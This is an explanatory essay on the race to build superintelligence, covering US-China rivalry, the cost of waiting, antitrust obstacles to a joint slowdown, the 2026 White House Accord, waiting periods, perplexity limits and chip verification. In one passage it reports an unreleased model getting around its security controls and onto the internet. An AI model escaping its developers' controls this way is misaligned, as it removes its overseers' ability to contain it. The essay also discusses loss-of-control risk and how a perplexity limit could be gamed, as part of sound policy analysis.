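### Does it matter who wins?

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last forever, because it could watch, manipulate and coerce its people so well that they couldn't overthrow it. Rendall and his co-authors call this fear reasonable. But like Katzke and Futerman, they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in the United States.

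Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has a similar worry about companies. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will be able to use it. According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an abundance of jobs* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He has a commercial reason to think so, since a rule restricting superintelligence to one or two trusted companies might exclude Meta. But people with absolute power have rarely used it well, which supports his view.

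Zuckerberg also wants to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Someone can want both wide access at home and a lead over China, but wide access is harder to combine with a race for a decisive advantage, because the winner would have the concentrated power that Zuckerberg objects to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it makes no difference who wins. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". They argue that good intentions won't help because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its developers want. They consider AI researchers worse placed than the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who had a well-understood machine and a safety manual.

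Who builds superintelligence matters only if its developers can keep control of it. If it would escape their control 99% of the time, who built it would matter in only 1% of cases, but if it would escape 20% of the time, who built it would matter in 80%. Much of the disagreement about whether the right side should hurry is therefore about how hard alignment is.

The rest of the case depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose racing raises America's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and there is no risk of extinction unless somebody races. Count an American victory as 1 and extinction as 0. An American who thought a Chinese victory was as bad as extinction should accept a risk of extinction of up to 37.5% in order to race. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.5, the limit falls to 17%, and if it is worth 0.9, to 3%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who all want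 America to win can still disagree about racing. Someone who expects life under Chinese leadership to be worse but still good should accept very little extra risk to avoid it.

### Will rivals carry on regardless?

"They will build it anyway" can mean two things. One is that Chinese companies will keep developing AI at about their present speed. This is hard to doubt, and it is enough to put whoever pauses alone at a disadvantage. The other is that the Chinese government will put all its resources into superintelligence even if the American government doesn't. Supporters of an American Manhattan Project need this stronger claim, since American companies are already ahead without such a project.

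Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that anyone can be certain a rival will race no matter what. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to do so, because they don't find that situation realistic. China's choices depend partly on what the United States does. If Americans start a crash project, Chinese leaders may conclude that they need one too, and that there is no point in proposing restraint.

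The 2024 commission may have risked this. Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission's report for citing no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage.

China is not the only possible rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Hardly any of these projects could pay for a frontier model today, but Rendall and his co-authors expect algorithms to keep improving until people can build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. So the claim that somebody will build it anyway gets stronger the longer a pause has to last. It is a good reason to doubt that a ban could hold forever, but a much weaker reason to think that a delay of a few years would achieve nothing.

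### Is China racing to superintelligence?

At least one large Chinese company says it wants to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap that begins with AGI and eventually leads to AI that improves itself and surpasses people. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed much more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as his company's goal. The shrinking gap between Chinese and American models shows that these ambitions are serious.

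But a roadmap from a company that sells cloud computing is partly advertising, and it is not government policy. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and was mostly interested in particular applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this, since it focuses on getting businesses and public services to use AI.

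Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few signs of a race. In 2025, governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. A state that thought it was competing for world domination would probably not give its models away. Rendall and his co-authors reached the same conclusion in October 2026. They didn't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they didn't think China was talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if the government helps them go faster.

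Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that in September 2026, while Trump was talking about winning, China was promoting cooperation and objecting to the idea that AI governance was a contest. This adds only weak evidence that China isn't racing, because a country racing from behind would also want its rival to slow down.

A more serious problem with the evidence from secrecy and investment is that it would not reveal a race between companies, which is the kind that already exists. Using the same signs, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that nobody was in a race to AGI in 2025, including the United States, where several companies were openly competing to build it. Rendall and his co-authors likewise note that the American government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would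 be odd if it were in a race. These signs are good for detecting a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

Most likely, some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, but the Chinese government is not yet racing to build it. This could be wrong if there is a secret project, and the government could change its mind quickly, since it has capable companies to work with. It would be a worrying sign if China stopped its researchers from travelling, kept its best models secret, or moved scarce chips from many companies to one.

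### What would waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, even if nobody were racing. Zuckerberg expects it to bring new businesses and discoveries as well as better health, and delay would postpone these too.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh these losses against the danger. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient might die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill him.

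Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it now would kill everyone with probability x. Launching still raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of more than a thousand, the limit would be 33%.

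This compares launching now with never launching. It is usually better to wait for a while if safety research is making progress. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
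| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit of reducing the risk of catastrophe is greater than the loss from people dying in the meantime. At 10% a year, the two balance when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%, and that is the best time to launch in this model.

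That figure depends heavily on how many people die while the world waits. Bostrom assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people won't reach the dangerous ages for decades. With 0.75% in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The actual best wait would be slightly shorter, since the death rate among people now alive rises as they age.

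Bostrom's results also change if people care less about years in the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of not waiting at all. But there is more reason to hurry if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

A larger omission is everyone not yet born, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out. He notes that his own earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if they made extinction less likely. He also warns that the paper doesn't by itself imply any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objects, in *Full speed ahead!*, that a policymaker might take the calculations literally. He thinks most people would be appalled by the idea of accepting even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Nobody has asked them,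 and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence.

Concern for future generations can also be a reason not to wait. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay reduces the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and tends to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

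Even if Bostrom's assumptions are right, they support launching early, which is different from racing. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a real AGI to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it fully. A developer with a rival close behind would find it hard to wait.

The harm from delay may also be small compared with the danger. In Gan's scenario, the laboratories took 51 months longer when they followed a common rule instead of racing. At the present death rate, about 260 million people, or 3% of the world's population, would die in that time. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the slower pace would still save more of the people now alive if it reduced the risk by more than about 3 percentage points, and in Gan's scenario it reduces the risk by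 71 points.

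## Why is it hard for companies to slow down together?

In Gan's scenario, a common rule makes the laboratories take their time. The AI industry has no such rule, so the companies would have to agree on one themselves or persuade a government to impose it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said publicly that they wanted a slower race. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some training, but no companies had announced a shared limit.

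### What a company loses by slowing alone

A company that slows down alone still has to pay for its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed so much money to computing power that they need to keep growing to afford it. If a rival releases a better model in the meantime, customers may switch to it. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models may also leave.

Investors have so far been more patient than one might expect. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day it announced that it had delayed its next model. In September Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. But one morning's trading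 is weak evidence, and Anthropic's delay was short. Investors might react very differently to a company that stopped for a year while its rivals carried on.

Some people also fear that a less careful company would take the place of one that stopped. Roger Dearnaley applies this argument to Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has a 50% chance of finishing first, the chance that things go well is 70%, so stopping looks worse.

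This assumes the 80% and the 60% are fixed. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, both numbers fall, and if they fall by more than 10 points, Anthropic would do better to stop. Most of the race models suggest that an extra competitor close to the front adds danger, but they can't be used to determine whether it adds 5 points or 20.

### When does an agreement break the law?

An agreement would spare each company most of these losses, because its rivals would slow down too. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements.

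In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists four antitrust risks for AI companies that cooperate on safety: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing competitively sensitive information. A joint pause comes closest to restricting output, because the companies would be agreeing not to make better products.

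Antitrust law may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the court replied that nobody can defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, although the carmakers had fixed no prices. Their agreement hurt the public, whereas an AI slowdown might protect it, but in both cases competitors agree to develop a technology less than they could.

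Other kinds of cooperation are much safer. From the least risky to the most, they are roughly:

| What the companies do together | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Ask the government for a law | Very low, because the courts protect lobbying, even by competitors |
| Tell each other about accidents, or share methods of testing for dangers | Low, if they don't reveal commercial plans along the way |
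| Test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Low, for the same reason |
| Set common safety standards | Moderate, because companies can use standards to shut out rivals |
| Tell each other what they will train and when they will release it | High, because this makes it easy to coordinate |
| Agree to pause, or not to build models above some level | Highest, because it limits what they produce |

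A company can slow down on its own, and it can legally copy a rival that has slowed down, provided the two haven't agreed on it. But a company in a trust dilemma wants assurance that its rivals will slow down before it does so itself, and an exchange of assurances looks a lot like an agreement.

Antitrust law may deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow, because the rules for AI are unclear and anyone who wins an American antitrust suit can collect three times the damage. In 2024 the two American competition agencies withdrew joint guidelines in which they had accepted that competitors sometimes need to work together. Anthropic asked for new guidance on safety cooperation the same year. Felstead suggests that regulators could issue it, or that Congress could pass a law modelled on those that already protect joint research and information sharing. In November 2026 lawyers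 were still debating whether a slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put this question to several of them in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

### Promises that rivals can't check

Even if the law allowed an agreement, each company would need to know that the others were keeping it. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it trains one. After Anthropic announced its delay, one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of training and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that somebody would surely blow the whistle on such a public deception. The possibility of a whistleblower offers some protection, but a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model would want more.

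The companies could open their records to each other to show that they were keeping their promises, but the records would reveal the kind of plans that competition law discourages rivals from sharing. An outside inspector would avoid this problem, because it could confirm that a company had kept its promise without revealing anything else.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one way this might work. During training, the developer regularly sends an auditor a hash of the model, a short code computed from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The hash proves which version existed on which date without revealing the weights. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, which could start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one version early,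 for instance to fight a model that was already causing damage.

An auditor would still have to make sure that nobody was using a version the developer hadn't registered. That requires access to the developer's computers and staff, which a developer is unlikely to grant unless its rivals do too.

### The company left out

Suppose four of the five leading American developers stop for six months, and the fifth, which is three months behind, continues at its usual speed. When the others resume, it will be three months ahead. The four can foresee this, so they may refuse to stop without the fifth. The fifth can then demand better terms for joining. If it depended on copying the others, it would progress more slowly while they were stopped, but it might still overtake them.

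An agreement to slow down would also have to cover companies that are not yet in front. Several well-known researchers have left the big developers to start their own companies. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, and his former colleague John Schulman is chief scientist of Thinking Machines. An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. A short American pause would use up only part of America's lead over them, but a long one could use up all of it.

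A law would deal with most of this inside one country. It would bind every company there, including new ones, and could give inspectors the right to enter. Companies that obey a law are also much less likely to face an antitrust suit than companies that make a private deal. The US government can hold a company back. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). So it makes sense that people in the industry who tried to slow the race in 2026 began by appealing to Washington.

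### The appeals of July and September

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind. They warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

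The statement's signatories want to make a slowdown possible but are not yet asking anyone to slow down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Mowshowitz thinks most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents expect it to, since those opponents don't foresee such a sudden acceleration.

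Critics called the statement naive about China and suspected the companies of wanting rules that would suit them. Some asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop on its own, a complaint with merit, according to The AI Daily Brief. That is a fair question for Amodei, who runs a company, but most of the others who signed don't run one. Schulman said he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

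OpenAI made its own appeal on 6 September, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before the appeal, and that two days later it revealed that it had an even stronger one. A company that has just pulled ahead would benefit if everyone stayed where they were. Pachocki may have been alarmed by the same progress that put OpenAI in front, so the timing doesn't show that he was insincere. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

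Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, what worried him was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

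1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
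3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Each step deals with a different obstacle. Embedded evaluators let outsiders see whether a company is keeping its word, government support would reduce the legal risk, and global coordination would bring in the companies that an American deal leaves out. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. It could act alone because this step means giving up some secrecy but little speed.

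The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that a faster race requires, so he is no more neutral than the others.

### Safety or collusion?

Within a week, American competition lawyers were warning that a joint slowdown might be an unlawful agreement (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). Subscribers then sued the four developers whose leaders had just agreed with each other, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for their products (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). To win, the subscribers would normally have to show that the companies had made an agreement, not merely expressed the same opinion.

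The companies wanted protection from such suits, so they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce competition law, also questioned their sincerity in asking for more regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Opponents of big technology companies were just as suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and argues for organising safety talks in another way.

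A joint slowdown could be good business for the leading companies. If none of them builds a much better model, none has to spend billions keeping up, and their current models stay valuable for longer. Newcomers might also struggle with the cost of audits and paperwork, which weighs more on small companies.

But who gains depends on the rule. A limit on only the most capable models holds back the leaders and gives everyone behind them time to catch up, so it would be an odd way for the leaders to shut out competitors. It would protect them only once a challenger had caught up and wanted to overtake them. Mowshowitz quotes two of Amodei's other positions that are also hard to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed every safety law, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal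 government's.

The charge is more convincing against an exemption than against a law. With a broad exemption, the companies could set the limit wherever it suited them. If a regulator set the limit after hearing from smaller companies and customers, the leading companies would have less chance to do this. Even if they stand to profit from a slowdown, the danger they describe may still be real.

### The White House Accord

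What the companies got from Washington was neither an exemption nor a law. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump now prefers for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

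1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
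4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

None of this limits speed. A company could fully comply with all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow, unless the controls revealed a problem that took time to fix. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, though the text allows for later laws.

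The accord partly addresses the difficulty of seeing inside a company by calling for an outside auditor. But the auditor reports to the company's board. That may help directors restrain their managers, but it doesn't let OpenAI check whether Anthropic is keeping a promise. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The White House's approval makes the federal government less likely to sue over those meetings, but it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

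David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei called it "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and more independent.

### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down further on its own, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, before the developer trains it to be useful and safe. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

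He also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic describes it as an experiment.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. This is one of his five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and pacing frontier development more generally. He would also let the government block the release of a dangerous model, and even its training or internal use.

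### How six weeks shrinks to three days

Lifland reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The project's forecasters used their computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and compared the expected course of progress with and without the delay. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so each result is the middle of a wide range.

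The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic has delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better methods. Anthropic can use them all when pretraining starts in January, so the new model will be better than the one it would have started in November. The company can also keep improving its current models through later stages of training. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

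A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with every new model. Each wait holds up the AI that would have helped with the next round of research, so the delays add up:

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

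The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's medians. The last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same project's model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because, during each wait, research continues with the best model that has already finished its own wait, which is only slightly worse. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

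Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the longer wait in their results gains less time per day than the shorter one.

These numbers measure only when dangerous AI arrives, and Amodei gave a different reason for the six-week delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could improve safety far more than postponing dangerous AI by three days would. But the estimate helps explain why a company in a close race could accept such a delay. Anthropic could lose customers if its next product arrives six weeks late, while its research would hardly fall behind. A delay that also stopped research would do more for safety, but it would set Anthropic further back in the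 race.

### Is it enough?

Olle Häggström thinks it is nowhere near enough. After Amodei's September essay, he compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that he should have said 85 instead. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will come before people lose control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate, and it is more than twice the 37 days in Gould and Bostock's results.

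Häggström objects even more to the condition Amodei attaches to a longer wait. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but he won't impose that on Anthropic while its competitors are free to ignore it. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

Amodei doesn't accept that Anthropic is on such a course. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also thinks a leading company has more influence over how carefully its rivals behave, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right about the risk, a few extra weeks wouldn't justify giving up the lead, but if Häggström is right, there is no benefit in keeping it, because the lead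 only determines which company causes the disaster.

Mowshowitz also criticizes Amodei for asserting, without argument, that good management and moderate caution will be enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, apart from their effects on jobs and society, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He still supports much of Amodei's legislation and agrees that America's lead over China is long enough to allow reasonable precautions.

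The AI Futures Project also likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one. Two forecasters, elifland and romeo (2026), compare such a wait with a cap on the share of computing power that a company may use to make its models more capable, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They think the cap is about as good or slightly better. They would ideally have both, because a cap slows research at once, while a wait does more in the long run.

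### What the other companies did

OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an unreleased model got around its security controls and onto the internet. As of early December, Google, Meta and xAI did not appear to have announced a comparable delay.

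Pachocki has suggested what a shared limit might look like. He would have developers promise not to go beyond certain levels of "perplexity and other measurements" until researchers got better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

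A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

A limit on pre-training perplexity is harder to dispute than a company's own judgement that its model is safe, but a company could still cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit on how low perplexity may go. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

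Companies could also keep discovering better methods under the limit, as long as they didn't use them in pretraining. A company that broke the agreement, or waited for the limit to expire, could then apply all of these methods at once and return to roughly where it would have been without the limit. Spies could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for a company to reach fully automated AI research through later stages of training alone, which the perplexity limit would not restrict.

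They would still welcome it, because improving a flawed common standard is easier than creating a new one, and they would add limits on new pretraining methods. They also want a reasonable third party to decide whether each company is complying, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. For now, Anthropic has a 14-day wait and OpenAI has an idea for a different kind of limit. Neither can easily tell whether the other is giving up as much.

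## Why is it hard for governments to agree to slow down?

A national law could slow down every AI company in one country, but rivals abroad could carry on. A slowdown that covered all the leading developers would need both the American and Chinese governments to agree. In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they didn't agree to limit AI development.

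Even two governments that wanted a limit would have to settle what to limit and how to check it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that a country might refuse to restrict its own companies unless it can see that its rivals are behaving similarly. In a trust dilemma, being able to see each other's behavior could be enough to make both sides hold back.

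### What an agreement could limit

Developers need chips, large training runs, better algorithms and, increasingly, AI that helps with the research. Another state could observe some of these much more easily than others:

| What the agreement limits | What another state could observe | What it could not observe without help |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip factories, exports, very large data centres | Smuggled chips, old stocks, small data centres |
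| Large training runs | That a big data centre is using a lot of power | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Research on algorithms | Published papers, hiring, researchers' travel | Unpublished ideas and small experiments |
| Use of AI to build AI | Little beyond what companies announce | Which tasks the AI is doing, and how much they speed up research |

Chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips designed outside China, so inspectors could record new chips as they leave its factories. Finding the millions already in use would take longer. China is also building its own chip industry, and foreigners couldn't count the chips it makes without China's cooperation. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks the Chinese industry is "probably many years behind",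 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications it takes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. A thousand H100s would therefore need

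10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days, to do 10²⁴ operations, which is more than OpenAI needed for GPT-3 in 2020 and much less than it needed for GPT-4.

A limit on the computing power used in training weakens as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what would have taken about 180 times as many at the start. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under an agreement, since researchers use computing power to test their ideas. But to stay effective, the limit would still have to fall over time or come with restrictions on research.

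Research is much harder to observe, because a good idea may need only a few people and a small experiment. The use of AI to build AI is even harder to single out, because an AI agent fixing a bug in training software is doing much the same thing as one fixing a bug in a bank's software. Governments might have to limit it indirectly, by making companies wait before using new models for research or by capping the computing power they use for research. Either would require access to the companies' records.

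### Watching from outside

An ideal check would prove to one state that another was keeping the rules without revealing either side's most important secrets. For AI, those secrets include model weights, the methods that produced them, and any military work done on the same computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements and concluded that states could probably verify many of them, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

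*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they require. A state can do five by itself: study satellite and thermal images, encourage informants, monitor power use, examine customs records, and trace financial transactions. Three more require permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two require agreements about hardware that let chips report their location or what they are doing.

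Satellites are good at finding the largest data centres, but smaller ones are easier to hide. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, as much as the homes in a fair-sized city. A thousand need only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse, but they could still do 10²⁴ operations in a month. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects rogue data centres to be difficult to detect. It therefore recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for hidden data centres.

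### Checking the chips and what they do

To track chips, inspectors would need a register that starts at the factory and follows each chip to the site that uses it. They could then visit registered sites and spot-check the chips there against the register. Owners would have to account for broken chips too, because otherwise stolen chips could be reported as broken.

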